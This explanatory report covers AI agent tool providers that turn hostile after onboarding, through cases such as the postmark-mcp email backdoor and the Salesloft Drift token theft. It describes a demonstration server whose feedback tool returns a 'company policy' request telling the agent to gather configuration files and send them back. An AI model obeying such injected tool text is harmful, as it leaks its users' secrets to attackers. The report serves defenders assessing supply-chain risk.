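# When a Trusted AI Tool Provider Is Compromised After Onboarding

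## What a tool provider is trusted with, and what onboarding checks

An AI agent is a program in which a language model works on a task over many steps by operating other software. A model alone produces only text, so the user must carry out the steps it suggests by hand, such as opening the calendar, finding the document and sending the email (Granados, 2026, *MCP 2026 changes the rules*). A tool is software that lets the model take such a step itself. It accepts a request in a fixed format, acts on it and returns a result.

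An organisation can write its own tools, but it often gets them from a tool provider, the person or organisation that writes, hosts or publishes a tool. Onboarding is the process in which the organisation first checks and approves a provider and grants it access. A provider that passes these checks can still become a source of attack months later, while its approval remains in force.

In a hypothetical but ordinary case, a software company's agent reads the support mailbox, looks up an email's sender in a customer database, and fixes the bug the sender complained about.

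| Action | Software involved | Servers involved |
|---|---|---|
| Read the email | The AI application; a mail package by an independent developer | The model company's; the mail company's; the package registry's, at each update |
| Look up the customer | The AI application; a connector that a sales-software firm operates | The model company's; the connector firm's; the database host's |
| Change the code | A code editor; an AI extension for it; the libraries inside that extension | The model company's; the code-hosting service's; the extension marketplace's, at each update |

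These three actions depend on about ten outside parties. The company has probably signed contracts with a few of them and may not know the names of others, such as the volunteers who maintain a library inside the extension.

Many such connections now follow the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard that Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, introduced in November 2024. *Securing the Model Context Protocol (MCP)* (Errico, Ngiam and Sojan, 2025) divides the protocol into three parts. The host is the AI application that the user sees. A client inside the host maintains the connection to a server, which is the program that offers the tools, either on the user's machine or across the internet. The client requests a list of tools, and the server returns a tool definition for each, containing its name, a description and the input format. The model picks a tool by reading the descriptions.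 *MCP-38* (Shen, Toyoda and Leung, 2026), a catalogue of threats to the protocol, points out that the description is free text that the protocol does not validate.

### Four forms of tool

An installed package is a program that the customer downloads and runs on its own machines. It usually comes from a registry, a public service that distributes packages, such as npm for JavaScript or PyPI for Python. To release a version, the provider uses a publishing credential, which is the account, key or token that the registry accepts as proof of the right to publish under that name. Anyone who holds the credential or controls the registry can change the tool. Each release has its own version number, so customers can see the change if they look. Many don't look, because their configuration fetches the newest version automatically, which Errico and colleagues describe as common practice. The same paper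 notes that Claude Desktop, Cursor and similar applications start local MCP servers without a sandbox, which would limit what the servers can access. The package can therefore read the user's files and credentials and send data over the network, though the user may think of installing it as just connecting the agent to Slack.

Several AI coding assistants are extensions that users add to a code editor. According to *Extension runtime security*, in the documentation for Microsoft's widely used editor Visual Studio Code, an extension has the same permissions as the editor, so it can read and write files, make network requests and run other programs. The publisher or whoever controls the marketplace can replace the extension. The editor asks users to confirm that they trust a publisher when they first install one of its extensions, and later updates rely on that answer. Ramel (2026) reports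 that since version 1.123 the editor has waited two hours before automatically installing a newly published version, and the extension's details page shows the pending update. Publishers that Microsoft treats as trusted, including GitHub and OpenAI, skip the wait. In practice, the customer learns of a new version if somebody happens to open that page.

A hosted connector runs on the provider's servers and accesses the customer's accounts from there. An employee approves the link once. The service that holds the data then issues an access token, which lets software act on the account within a stated scope without a password, and the provider keeps the token for later use. The provider's staff can change the connector at any time, and the customer has no file to compare and usually no version number to check. A thief who copies the token doesn't need to alter the connector, because the customer's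 database will accept the thief's requests as coming from an approved source. Some organisations make this worse by sharing one token among all employees. Errico and colleagues observe that every action is then logged under the same identity, and that replacing the token means changing every user's configuration.

Like the other hosted form, a remote MCP server runs on the provider's machines and may hold access tokens, but it also sends text straight to the model. Under the current specification, Model Context Protocol's *Tools* (2026), the set of tools may change over time, and a server that supports change notices should send one to the client. No rule requires the client software to tell a person. The specification lists no version number among the fields of a tool definition. Errico and colleagues write that almost all hosts enable new tools as they appear, so if a server added a tool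 for deleting code repositories, the agent would gain that power without anyone's approval. The operator can also change the code behind a tool without changing its definition, which leaves the client no change to detect.

### What onboarding establishes

Reviewers usually examine a provider's identity, reputation, code or tool definitions, security certificates and requested permissions. Their findings date from different times.

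Identity checks establish who controlled a name when it was verified. On Microsoft's marketplace, a blue check mark means that the publisher proved ownership of a domain and has been in good standing for at least six months, according to Visual Studio Code. The official registry for MCP servers similarly ties each server's name to a GitHub account or a domain. Someone who steals the publishing credential can release software under the same name, with any check mark that name has. Model Context Protocol's *The MCP Registry* describes the registry as a store of metadata that points to packages elsewhere and leaves security scanning to npm, PyPI and the marketplaces that draw on it. Under the registry's moderation policy, also from Model Context Protocol, consumers should assume "minimal-to-no moderation". Errico and colleagues fear that users will mistake a listing for vetting, which seems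 a reasonable concern given how little a listing requires.

Reputation consists of ratings, reviews, download counts and the absence of known incidents. These describe versions that people have already used, so a long clean record is weaker evidence about the next release than one might expect.

A code review is more thorough, but it covers only the files that the reviewer read. For a remote server, the reviewer usually has no code to read and can only examine the tool definitions and try some calls on a given day. Automated scanning can also cover later updates. Microsoft's marketplace runs several antivirus engines over every new extension and every update, and also runs extensions in an isolated machine to watch their behaviour. These scans are suited to recognisable malware. They are much less likely to detect an email tool that starts adding one more recipient to each message, since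 the tool is meant to send email.

Certificates apply to the provider as an organisation. ISO/IEC 27001 sets requirements for managing information security, and ISO/IEC 42001 sets them for managing AI systems. An auditor compares the provider's processes with the standard, within an agreed scope and up to the date of the audit. Errico and colleagues find that neither standard has specific controls for MCP security, agent authentication or monitoring tool calls as they happen. This gap is easy to check against the standards, but the three work at Vanta, MintMCP and Darktrace, which sell products in this area, so their preferred remedies should be treated with some care.

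Of these findings, only permissions can remain binding after the review. If an access token allows only reading, the service that issued it will refuse write requests next year as it does today, whoever sends them. The reviewer then knows how much damage the provider could do, but not whether it will do any. Permissions are often broad. Errico and colleagues count over 90 tools in GitHub's official MCP server, including one that deletes files. MCP also lets a provider label a tool as read-only, but the label is the provider's own claim, not an enforced limit. The protocol's maintainers warn that a server can claim to be read-only and delete files anyway (Model Context Protocol, 2026). They add that most clients treat any installed server as trusted and draw no finer distinctions.

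### Four routes to compromise

A vetted provider can turn hostile through an insider, someone who already has legitimate authority over the tool. In September 2025, the developer of postmark-mcp, an unofficial email tool, made his own package copy users' outgoing mail to him. (*Systematization of Knowledge*, a survey of MCP risks by Gaire, Gyawali and colleagues (2025), instead uses "insider" for people inside the customer's organisation.) A sale can have the same effect, because the tool keeps the reputation its previous owner earned. InfoQ (2026) recounts how an attacker bought more than 30 plugins for WordPress, the website software, planted a backdoor in the first change and waited eight months before activating it.

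An outsider who breaches the provider gains the same position as a malicious insider. The intruder may steal the publishing credential, alter the provider's servers or copy the customer access tokens it holds. The practical difference for customers is that someone honest at the provider can still cancel the credential, withdraw the release and warn people. If the provider is a lone developer who has turned against his users, nobody there will warn them.

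Providers rely on other suppliers for libraries, build services and security scanners. Thoughtworks, a software consultancy, mentions Trivy, a scanner that developers run on their software, among the targets of a criminal group called TeamPCP. If an attacker compromises a component like this, the provider may unknowingly build and release a harmful version of its tool. The release would still pass a customer's authenticity check, because the provider's identity and publishing credential are genuine.

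The remaining route is through the distributor, meaning the registry or marketplace between provider and customer. On 29 October 2026, altered versions of Anthropic's Claude Code extension were available for about 11 hours in the marketplace of Cursor, an AI code editor, and affected up to 5,000 users. Help Net Security's *Claude Code extension poisoned with persistent SSH backdoor* (2026) traces one of them to Open VSX, a registry on which Cursor relies, and notes that nobody had reported a malicious version on Microsoft's own marketplace. Anthropic told Microsoft that no one had breached its systems, according to Mynavi News' *Claude Codeを装う悪意ある拡張機能がCursorで配布、SSHバックドア設置を試みる* (2026). This evidence suggests that the attack came through the distribution channel, but it does not establish how the attacker became able to publish there, and a stolen credential for that one listing would have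 produced much the same evidence.

An impostor differs from a provider compromised after onboarding because it never passed any check under its own identity. In 2025 a developer lost $500,000 in cryptocurrency after installing a fake extension for Solidity, a programming language, that copied the logo and description of the real one. SC Media's *Fake Visual Studio Code extension for Cursor led to $500K theft* reports that the fake ranked above the original in search results. Careful onboarding can stop this kind of attack by comparing the publisher with the known developer, Juan Blanco. The Hacker News' *Malicious VSX Extension "SleepyDuck" Uses Ethereum to Keep Its Command Server Alive* (2025) describes a harder case from that autumn, a Solidity extension from a publisher named "juan-bianco" that appeared in harmless form on 31 October and became malicious on 1 November. A code review on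 the first day would have passed it. But the publisher's name resembles Blanco's, and the attacker set up part of the control system that first day, so this was probably an impostor that delayed its attack by a day.

A tool can also be dangerous when its provider is honest. Errico and colleagues cite two examples. A flaw in mcp-remote, a package with more than 437,000 downloads, let a malicious server run commands on the user's machine, and a bug in Asana's MCP service exposed some customers' data to others. Mistaking a compromised provider for an honest one with a flawed tool, or the reverse, is harmful because the two call for opposite responses. A customer with a flawed tool wants the next version quickly, but if the provider is compromised, that version may contain the attack.

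### Why an agent raises the stakes

Malicious code in a package or an extension can steal files without a language model, and software companies faced this problem long before agents existed. Agents make this problem worse for three reasons.

Agents call tools repeatedly with nobody watching. The Model Context Protocol specification describes tools as "model-controlled" and recommends, but does not require, that a person always be able to refuse a call. A draft of the wider specification states that the protocol cannot enforce its own principles on consent. Gaire and colleagues describe human approval as the main, and often the only, defence against the risks of agents. Yet the protocol's maintainers report that developers of autonomous agents regard confirmation requests as friction and rely on sandboxes instead. An employee who sends six emails a day might notice an odd extra recipient,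 but a person is unlikely to notice one when an agent sends six hundred.

An agent also holds credentials for several services at once. The programmer Simon Willison coined the term "lethal trifecta" for the combination of access to private data, exposure to untrusted content and a means of sending data out. A single tool may supply only one of the three, but users routinely combine tools from several providers in a session, so the maintainers argue that the risk belongs to the session as a whole. Onboarding is poorly suited to detecting this risk because it checks providers one at a time.

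The agent may also follow instructions in a tool's text. Tool definitions enter the model's instructions automatically, and many hosts do not show them to the user by default. Tool results enter the model's context too. To demonstrate the problem, Errico and colleagues built a remote server with a working documentation tool and a feedback tool. The feedback tool returned a normal acknowledgement, followed by a request, in the name of company policy, for the agent to collect configuration files and send them back. The feedback tool needed no access to those files itself because the agent's other tools could provide it.

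## postmark-mcp: a developer who changed his own tool

Postmark delivers emails such as password resets, receipts and newsletters for other companies' software. In 2025 its parent company, ActiveCampaign, released an experimental MCP server that let AI assistants send mail through the service. ActiveCampaign told users to copy the code from GitHub, a site where developers share source code. It had not put the server on npm, where many JavaScript developers would look first.

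On 15 September 2025, a developer with the username phanpak uploaded a copy to npm under the name the company used on GitHub, postmark-mcp. He released new versions over the next two days, according to Snyk's *Malicious MCP Server on npm postmark-mcp Harvests Emails* (2025). Versions up to 1.0.15 worked as promised. Version 1.0.16, which The Hacker News (2025) dates to 17 September, had an extra line of code that put an address at giftshop.club, a domain apparently linked to the developer, in the blind-copy field of outgoing messages. Version 1.0.18 appeared the same day and still contained the line.

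The security company Koi discovered the change and asked the developer to explain it. He didn't reply, and he deleted the package from npm. Infosecurity Magazine's *Malicious AI Agent Server Reportedly Steals Emails* dates Koi's public report to 25 September, and Snyk found the package gone from npm that day. New users could therefore have downloaded the harmful code for about eight days at most. Copies already installed continued to send mail to giftshop.club. npm's rules allowed the developer to leave the package in place with a warning at every download. Deleting it gave his users no notice, so they had to learn of the problem from others.

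The developer published all the working versions within about two days, though most accounts mention fifteen of them, which suggests a long history. (The numbers 1.0.0 to 1.0.15 would make sixteen, if he used every number.) The release dates rule out the claim in Techzine's *Malware in MCP server reveals fundamental security problem* that the backdoor forwarded mail "for months".

### What the agent and the user could see

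The model had no way to notice the change from the text it received, and a more capable model would have done no better. In the code that Snyk published, the tool definition takes a recipient, a subject and a body, plus optional details such as attachments, but has no field for blind copies. The package added the extra address after the model made its request and before the message went to Postmark. It then returned a confirmation with the message's number, recipient and subject, all correct, but without the extra address.

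The user also had few ways to notice the blind copy. The intended recipient got the email as usual and could not see the extra address. The package's log listed only the intended recipient and the subject. The most likely place to find the extra address was Postmark's records of sent mail. Postmark later advised users to check their email logs, but few would have had a reason to do so before the warning.

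Network monitoring would probably have missed it too. The package sent each message to Postmark with the customer's own credential, as a legitimate version would, and Postmark's servers then delivered the copy. Snyk recommended that customers block giftshop.club at the edge of their networks. That might stop some other contact with the domain, but it would not stop these copies, because they did not go there directly from the customer's network.

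The theft was also narrower than most reports suggest. The package could copy only the mail that an assistant sent through it, although Koi wrote that users had handed over control of their entire email flow. A company's password resets, for example, normally bypass the package because they go to Postmark directly from the company's website. In version 1.0.18, the extra line affected only the tool for ordinary emails and not the separate tool for template-based emails. The copied mail could still be sensitive, since an assistant that answers customers or forwards documents may send contracts, invoices and credentials.

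### How the change came to light

Koi sells software that watches packages for changes in behaviour between versions. The software flagged version 1.0.16, and Koi's researchers then read the code and found the new line. Koi claims that its software caught the backdoor the moment it appeared and that no traditional security tool would have done so. The company has a commercial interest in this claim, and its report doesn't explain how the software identified the version as suspicious. The date of the alert is unclear. The Stack's *Postmark MCP dupe was quietly sending emails to a third-party* mentions 17 September, but this could be the date of the alert or of the update itself. If the alert came that day, about a week passed before the public warning.

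NopalCyber's *Malicious postmark-mcp npm Package Allows Email Exfiltration via MCP Ecosystem* (2025) argues that the change was too small for code analysis or dependency scanning to detect. This is true of scanners that look for familiar malware, but a small change is easier to notice for a person who compares the new version with the old one. Snyk found only one notable difference between versions 1.0.15 and 1.0.18, and a fixed outside address in an email tool is hard to overlook when little else has changed. Customers who updated automatically did not make this comparison.

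The package appeared on lists of known malware after the danger of new downloads had passed. Its entry in OSV, a public database of vulnerable and malicious software, dates from 26 September, the day after Koi's report. The entry, *MAL-2025-47604* (2025), marks the package as malicious from version 1.0.16 onwards. A company that checked its software against the database could use the entry to find copies it already had. This was still useful because those copies were active.

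### How many people it affected

Koi estimated that 300 organisations were using the package and that it was copying 3,000 to 15,000 emails a day, but presented these figures as a guess. Koi started from 1,500 downloads a week and assumed that a fifth of these represented active use by an organisation, and that each organisation sent 10 to 50 emails a day. Infosecurity Magazine repeated the figure of 300 organisations but gave the starting number as 15,000 users, a fifth of which would be 3,000, not 300.

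The starting figure of 1,500 downloads a week is doubtful, because The Hacker News reports only 1,643 downloads over the package's whole existence. The two figures can both be right if nearly all the downloads fell within one week, but then 1,500 was the count for that week rather than a weekly rate.

npm's rules on deletion offer a further check. Since January 2020, as npm (2020) announced, an owner has been able to delete a package more than 72 hours old only if it had fewer than 300 downloads in the past week. (It must also have a single owner, and no other package on npm may depend on it.) Suppose that the developer deleted postmark-mcp himself shortly before Koi's report. Fewer than 300 of the 1,643 downloads could then have come in its last week, so more than 1,300 must have come in the first few days, when he was releasing one version after another. If he deleted it earlier, within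 the first 72 hours, the package never had a second week. The inference fails only if npm's staff removed the package, and Koi and The Hacker News both attribute the deletion to the developer.

Automated traffic would produce a burst of downloads during a run of releases. npm's *numeric precision matters* explains that download counts include downloads by build servers, mirrors (servers that keep copies of the registry) and robots that analyse every package. Tenable's *Download pumping* describes an experiment in which researchers published many versions of test packages and recorded downloads without a single real user. ReversingLabs, a software security company, cites an estimate of 100 to 150 automated downloads from mirrors for every version. If phanpak published all nineteen versions from 1.0.0 to 1.0.18, his package averaged about 86 downloads per version, which is below that range.

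So automated traffic alone could account for every download, and the count doesn't support the figure of 300 organisations. Some people may still have used the package, since the volume of automated traffic varies and one download can serve many machines. But none of these accounts names an affected organisation, and the true number was probably far smaller than 300. The case shows how a developer can turn a tool against its users, but it is weaker evidence of how much harm this tool did.

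### A company's name on one developer's package

Postmark said it had "absolutely nothing to do with this package" and had not published its server on npm before the incident. No one had breached its email service. Users who believed they were installing the company's tool had given their mail to a developer the company had not authorised.

The package's details made this mistake more likely. The package used the company's product name, and its files listed Jabal Torres as the author. Torres works at Postmark and created the original server, and his name was apparently copied along with the code. He had no known connection with the npm package. A reviewer who looked him up would have found a real Postmark employee and might have looked no further. The phanpak account controlled releases, and npm showed that username separately.

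Koi describes that account's owner as a software engineer from Paris who used his real name and had a GitHub profile full of legitimate projects. He also maintained 31 other npm packages. The postmark-mcp package itself had only two days of releases behind it, so users must have trusted it mostly because of his record and Postmark's name.

phanpak was an insider to customers who knew he was an independent developer and accepted him as one. Customers who meant to approve Postmark were dealing with an impostor from the first day, even while the code was harmless. Koi's report describes him both ways. The difference matters because customers who wanted Postmark could have avoided the problem by asking the company where its server was available.

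Semgrep, which makes code-scanning tools, draws the lesson in *So the first malicious MCP server has been found on npm* (2025) that if a software company doesn't supply a tool people want, somebody else will. Postmark says the official server is now on npm as @activecampaign/postmark-mcp. The part before the slash is a scope, a prefix that only its owner can publish under. This helps people who know the full name, but anyone can still register a similar name without the prefix. OSV's *MAL-2026-5481* (2026) describes mcp-server-postgres, a package that imitated an official database server in this way.

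### What is known about his intent

The developer has given no public explanation and did not respond to Koi or Infosecurity Magazine. Koi speculates about money trouble, a bribe or a whim, without evidence for any of them. Semgrep thinks his motive will probably never be known.

Someone else may have taken over his account. NopalCyber states that the account "was compromised", but offers no evidence and elsewhere in the same advisory calls the account attacker-controlled. The destination of the emails, an address at giftshop.club, counts against a takeover. Koi thought that the site, which sells Paris-themed gifts, was probably another of the developer's projects, and the address began with "phan", like his username. A thief would have needed access to that mailbox as well, or the stolen mail would have gone to the victim of the takeover. An honest developer who discovered an intruder would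 also be expected to warn people when Koi wrote to him. This evidence is suggestive, but the developer's link to the domain rests on Koi's tentative impression.

An accident is harder to rule out than the reports imply. Developers sometimes copy test emails to themselves, and a man who released more than a dozen versions in two days might have published a test setting by mistake. That would explain why he used an address so easily traced to him, and embarrassment could explain the deletion. But he left the line in through version 1.0.18 and did not tell the people whose mail he had received, so deliberate theft is still more likely. Either way, a customer's immediate response is to remove the package and replace any credentials that the copied emails contained.

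### Insiders who gain control later: XZ Utils and polyfill.io

The developer of postmark-mcp controlled his package from the start, whereas the attacker who compromised XZ Utils, a set of compression programs included in most versions of Linux, first had to earn control. Someone using the name Jia Tan began contributing useful changes in 2021. The project's only maintainer, Lasse Collin, was an unpaid volunteer with limited time, and in 2022 several unfamiliar accounts complained about the slow pace and pressed him to accept help. Many investigators believe these accounts belonged to the same operation. By early 2023 Jia Tan was publishing releases. Versions 5.6.0 and 5.6.1, from February and March 2024, contained a backdoor that on some systems let the holder of a secret key run commands through SSH, the standard program for remote login. Andres Freund, an engineer at Microsoft, noticed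 that logins were taking about half a second longer than usual, traced the delay to XZ Utils and warned the public on 29 March 2024. By then the backdoor had reached test versions of Debian and Fedora but few systems in ordinary use. Nobody has publicly established who Jia Tan was.

Polyfill.io supplied scripts that helped older browsers display modern websites. Once a website owner added a link to the service, each visitor's browser fetched the script directly from polyfill.io, so whoever owned the domain could change what visitors received at any time. In February 2024 a company called Funnull bought the domain and the project's GitHub account. Andrew Betts, who had created the original project, urged websites to remove the link at once, and the network companies Cloudflare and Fastly offered safe copies of the scripts. In June the security firm Sansec reported that polyfill.io was redirecting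 some mobile visitors to a betting site, and it estimated that more than 100,000 websites used the service. The added code ran only at certain hours and avoided visitors who appeared to be site administrators, the people most likely to investigate. The domain's registrar shut it down within days. When the United States Treasury sanctioned Funnull in 2025, it accused the company of altering the code deliberately.

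### Which onboarding checks could have caught them

Checking the publisher's identity would have been enough to protect a postmark-mcp customer who wanted the official tool. The official instructions pointed to GitHub, and Semgrep notes that customers who followed them would have avoided the attack. A reviewer could also have asked why the package had no link to its source code. ReversingLabs' *postmark-mcp*, a scan of version 1.0.18, lists the missing link among its warnings, along with the package's recent publication and rare use by other software. It also counts one contributor and no dependent packages. These findings would have justified a closer look but not automatic rejection, because MCP was less than a year old at the time and many honest servers were equally new and had a single author.

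A customer who knowingly chose phanpak's version had much weaker protection. Phanpak's identity appeared genuine, and a review of any version up to 1.0.15 would have found working code. Narrow permissions would not have helped much, because the customer had approved the tool to send email. Requiring security certificates would have excluded phanpak, but also nearly every other independent developer. The customer's remaining defenses were to examine the update, or to avoid it for a while by pinning the version or delaying new releases.

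Most organisations never decided to onboard XZ Utils, because it arrived as part of Linux. Those that did review it before 2023 would have assessed Collin, who was honest. A reviewer in early 2024 would have found a second maintainer with two years of useful work, and might well have considered this an improvement on depending on one overworked volunteer. An identity check might have raised doubts about Jia Tan, but open-source projects routinely accept work from people who use pseudonyms. The most promising check was to compare the downloadable release with the public source code, because Jia Tan had put part of the attack in a build script that appeared only in the release. The comparison would have exposed the script, but releases often contain generated material that the source code lacks, so a reviewer would still have had to recognise which difference mattered.

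For years, a customer who checked the original owner of polyfill.io would have been correctly reassured, but the sale made that check out of date. Unlike the change to postmark-mcp, the sale was public, about four months before Sansec's report, so a customer who reviewed the service again when it changed hands had time to stop using it. That requires someone to keep a list of outside services and follow news about their owners, which is a lot to expect for a free script that a web developer may have added ten years earlier. A reviewer could instead have objected at the outset to the website running whatever the domain's owner sent on each visit, and asked the developer to host a copy of the script on the company's own server.

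## Salesloft Drift: stolen access with no change to the software

Drift is an AI chatbot that companies add to their websites. It can appear as a small chat icon on a homepage, according to AJC's *At least 700 organizations potentially impacted by hack of Atlanta tech firm* (2025). The sales-software company Salesloft bought Drift in February 2024. In August 2025, an intruder used access tokens stolen from Drift to copy data out of Salesforce, the service in which many of Drift's customers keep their sales records and support requests. The intruder did not need to alter the chatbot, unlike the developer of postmark-mcp, who had to add a line of code to his tool.

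### How the chatbot came to hold its customers' tokens

A chatbot can answer questions without access to anyone's accounts. But Drift was more useful to a sales team if it could also, for example, record a visitor's details in the team's customer database, so Salesloft let customers connect it to other services. CyberScoop's *Salesloft Drift compromised en masse, impacting all third-party integrations* reports that a Salesloft guide listed 58 of these services.

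According to the instructions in Salesloft's *Trust Center*, an administrator connected Drift to Salesforce by opening Drift's settings, logging in to Salesforce and authorising the connection. Salesforce then issued an access token and a refresh token, and Drift stored both. A program can exchange a refresh token for a new access token when the old one expires.

Access tokens of this kind are bearer tokens. *The OAuth 2.0 Authorization Framework* (Jones and Hardt, 2012), the internet standard for bearer tokens, specifies that anyone who has one can use it as any other holder can, without proving possession of a cryptographic key. Salesforce therefore does not check that the sender is really Drift unless the customer has set further limits.

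A second login factor, such as a code sent to a phone, offers no protection here, because the administrator already supplied it when approving the connection. Salesloft had reassured customers, in an earlier notice about password attacks on users of the data service Snowflake, that its staff needed a second factor to log in to Snowflake. That was a good precaution against stolen passwords, but it did not protect tokens stored on a server.

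Storing many customers' tokens in one place made Drift an attractive target. Tyler McLellan, an analyst at Google, said that a single token stolen from Salesloft gave the intruder access to the tokens of any organisation linked to Drift (CyberScoop's *Hundreds of Salesforce customers impacted by attack spree*).

### From Salesloft's code to its customers' records

Salesloft hired Mandiant, Google's incident-response firm, to investigate. Mandiant dates the start of the intrusion to 22 March 2025, more than four months before the theft of customer data began. Between March and June, the intruder had access to Salesloft's GitHub account, downloaded code, added a guest user and set up workflows, which are automated jobs. The intruder also copied environment variables, the settings a program reads when it runs, which often include passwords and keys. The intruder then entered Drift's systems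 at Amazon Web Services (AWS), a cloud-hosting company, and obtained the tokens for customers' connections.

Some steps in this attack are still unexplained. In September 2025, CyberScoop's *Salesloft Drift security incident started with undetected GitHub access* noted that Salesloft had not explained how the intruder entered the GitHub account or got from there into AWS. Mandiant's later summary says that the intruder used Salesloft's personal access tokens for GitHub, but not where the tokens came from. The intruder most likely got into AWS with secrets copied from GitHub, especially since Salesloft afterwards replaced secrets it had found in its code, but Salesloft has not confirmed this.

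The exports from Salesforce ran from 8 August to at least 18 August, according to Google's report on the attack, *Widespread Data Theft Targets Salesforce Instances via Salesloft Drift* (Larsen, Lin and colleagues, 2025). The intruder queried records of accounts, users, sales opportunities and support cases and exported them in large volumes, using a Python program to automate the work for each organisation. The intruder then searched the data for AWS keys, passwords and Snowflake tokens, and Google believes that collecting such credentials was the main purpose. Support cases are a sensible place to look for them, because people who need help with a fault often paste in their settings. According to McLellan, the intruder searched the data after moving it to other servers, where the victims could not observe the search.

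The breach extended beyond Salesforce. On 9 August, the intruder used tokens for Drift Email, another part of the product, to read email in what Google calls a "very small number" of Google Workspace accounts. The intruder could reach only accounts that had been specifically connected to Drift. Google confirmed this on 28 August. Until then, Salesloft had been telling customers who did not connect Drift to Salesforce that they were unaffected, so some of them lost about a week when they could have been replacing credentials.

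On 20 August, Salesloft and Salesforce revoked all of Drift's active access and refresh tokens for Salesforce. Google said the attacks stopped at that point, and the FBI's *Cyber Criminal Groups UNC6040 and UNC6395 Compromising Salesforce Instances for Data Theft* (2025) says the revocation ended the intruder's access to Salesforce through Drift. But Salesloft's first notice asked administrators to log in and reconnect Drift. This was risky because each new connection gave a new token to a provider that did not yet know how the intruder had got in. Salesforce disabled the connection about a week later. Salesloft took all of Drift offline on 5 September, the date Mandiant gives for the end of the intrusion, and brought it back on 16 September. None of these accounts mentions the theft of a replacement token, so the customers who reconnected may have been lucky.

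Some customers had connected Drift to other services with API keys, which serve much the same purpose as access tokens but which the customers managed themselves. Salesloft could not cancel these keys centrally, so about a week after the first notice it began asking each customer to cancel them in each service.

### What the figure of 700 means

Most reports of the attack mention 700 victims. The number comes from Austin Larsen, who co-wrote Google's report and told CyberScoop that Google was aware of "over 700 potentially impacted organizations". The report doesn't give this figure or list the victims. Salesforce said on the same day that the attack had affected a "small number of customers". Salesforce has so many customers that this could be true of 700.

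The number of organisations that lost data could be lower than Google's count, which may include companies that were targeted but lost nothing. In *The Salesloft incident*, Okta, which makes login software, reports that somebody tried to use a stolen Drift token on its Salesforce account. The attempts failed because Okta accepted connections only from approved network addresses.

The figure may also be too low. Google repeated it unchanged on 28 August, after finding that the theft extended beyond Salesforce, and Mandiant was still checking whether one victim was a former Drift customer. A count of Drift's customers would not include the people whose passwords and keys were in those customers' support records.

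### What Cloudflare found in its logs

The network company Cloudflare used Drift to let website visitors contact it and Salesforce to handle support requests. Cloudflare (2025) published a detailed timeline of the theft. All times are in UTC.

| Date and time | Activity in Cloudflare's Salesforce account |
|---|---|
| 12 August, 22:14 | Login with the stolen credential from an address at AWS; one second later, a request for a list of all record types |
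| 13 August, 19:33 | Second login; a request for the structure of support cases, then a broad query that returned case data |
| 14 August, 00:17 to 11:09 | Counts of accounts, contacts and users; queries about how support staff handled cases; a check on whether this was a live system or a test copy; a request for the limits on automated use |
| 16 August, 19:28 | A count of all support cases |
| 17 August, 11:11 to 11:15 | Login from an address at DigitalOcean, another hosting company; a bulk export of the text of support cases; deletion of the export job |

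The final export took less than three and a half minutes. The intruder deleted the job 24 seconds later, which removed the main evidence, but Cloudflare reconstructed the theft from the remaining logs. Larsen and colleagues told other victims that the intruder's deletion of jobs had not affected their logs.

The most reliable sign of the intrusion was the IP address each request came from. Salesloft has a list of the addresses Drift uses, and it told companies whose products connect to Drift to treat a successful connection from any other address as suspect. Checking only the hosting provider might have missed the first logins, because they came from AWS, where Drift also had systems. The intruder's requests also carried software names such as "Salesforce-Multi-Org-Fetcher", which would be unusual for a chatbot. But a program can be set to send any name, so a more careful intruder could have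 removed this clue.

The requests were also odd. A chatbot that passes on messages from visitors has little reason to list every type of record or check whether it is connected to a test copy. Cloudflare believes the intruder looked up the usage limits to avoid detection, but the intruder may just have wanted to make sure a large export would finish.

All this was much easier to see afterwards. Cloudflare says its response began on 23 August, when Salesforce and Salesloft notified it, six days after the export and three days after Salesloft had revoked the tokens. Cloudflare sells security services, so a lack of expertise probably does not explain the delay. The intruder's requests went directly to Salesforce and never crossed Cloudflare's network. Cloudflare says records of traffic between two outside companies can be difficult to collect, but it now urges security teams to collect them.

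Cloudflare searched the stolen text and found 104 tokens for its own services, which customers had included in support requests. It replaced all of them and saw no suspicious use of any. On 9 August, three days before first logging in to Cloudflare's Salesforce account, the intruder had tested a token that Cloudflare had issued to a customer, but it was invalid. Cloudflare does not know where the token came from, but suggests that the intruder may have found it in another Drift customer's data. If so, the intruder was already trying stolen credentials on the second day of the campaign.

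### Why checks on the software had nothing to examine

A customer that compared the files it received from Drift each day would have found nothing, because the theft did not depend on a new version. The same check would have revealed the line of code added to postmark-mcp. Pinning would have kept the customer on the approved version, which was as exposed as any other. A digital signature can show that a file came from its publisher unaltered, but the intruder sent requests to Salesforce with genuine tokens, so there was no file to verify.

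The intruder might also have been able to change the software. Someone who can add users and automated jobs to a company's GitHub account may be able to alter its code. The short script that customers put on their websites loads the chatbot from Drift, so a harmful change to the chatbot could have reached the customers' visitors without any action by the customers, as happened with polyfill.io. Neither Salesloft nor Google reports such a change. The intruder didn't need one to get in, because the stolen tokens already gave access, and stealing them left nothing on the websites for a visitor or an administrator to notice.

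As with postmark-mcp, the language model played no part in the theft. The same attack would work against any hosted product that holds tokens for its customers' accounts. In late October 2025, attackers did much the same to Gainsight, another business application connected to Salesforce, according to Okta's *First Drift, now Gainsight*. AI tools could still easily add to the problem, because an assistant becomes more useful with every account it can reach, and each account gives its provider another token to protect.

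A review of Drift's code at onboarding would therefore have missed the main danger. Asking which records Drift could read would have been more useful. Cloudflare's customers were affected because a token issued for a website chatbot also gave access to the text of their support cases, which a reviewer could have questioned from the start. Limiting a token's scope and lifetime is itself a defence. The reviewer could also have asked how Salesloft stored its customers' tokens, although an outsider would have struggled to verify the answer.

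### Context.ai and Vercel

In April 2026, an intruder used stolen tokens to get into Vercel, a company that hosts websites and applications for software developers. Vercel (2026) traces the breach to Context.ai, a small AI company whose product a Vercel employee used. The product, an office suite released in June 2025, had agents that could build documents and presentations and act in a user's other applications.

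Context.ai's *Security Update* (2026) confirms most of this route. In March 2026, the company found an intruder in its AWS systems, hired the security firm CrowdStrike to investigate, and shut the product down. Only in April did it learn, partly from Vercel, that the intruder had probably also taken users' access tokens. At least one Vercel employee had signed up with a work account and granted the product "Allow All" permissions. Trend Micro traces the intrusion at Context.ai to an infection in about February with Lumma Stealer, a program that steals credentials, but neither Context.ai nor Vercel mentions this in its statement.

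The intruder used access from Context.ai to take over the employee's Google Workspace account and then the employee's Vercel account. From there, the intruder reached Vercel's internal systems and decrypted some customers' environment variables. Neither company explains how a stolen token led to control of the whole Google account. Vercel calls the variables "non-sensitive", meaning that customers had not marked them as sensitive in its product, and it advised replacing any passwords and keys among them.

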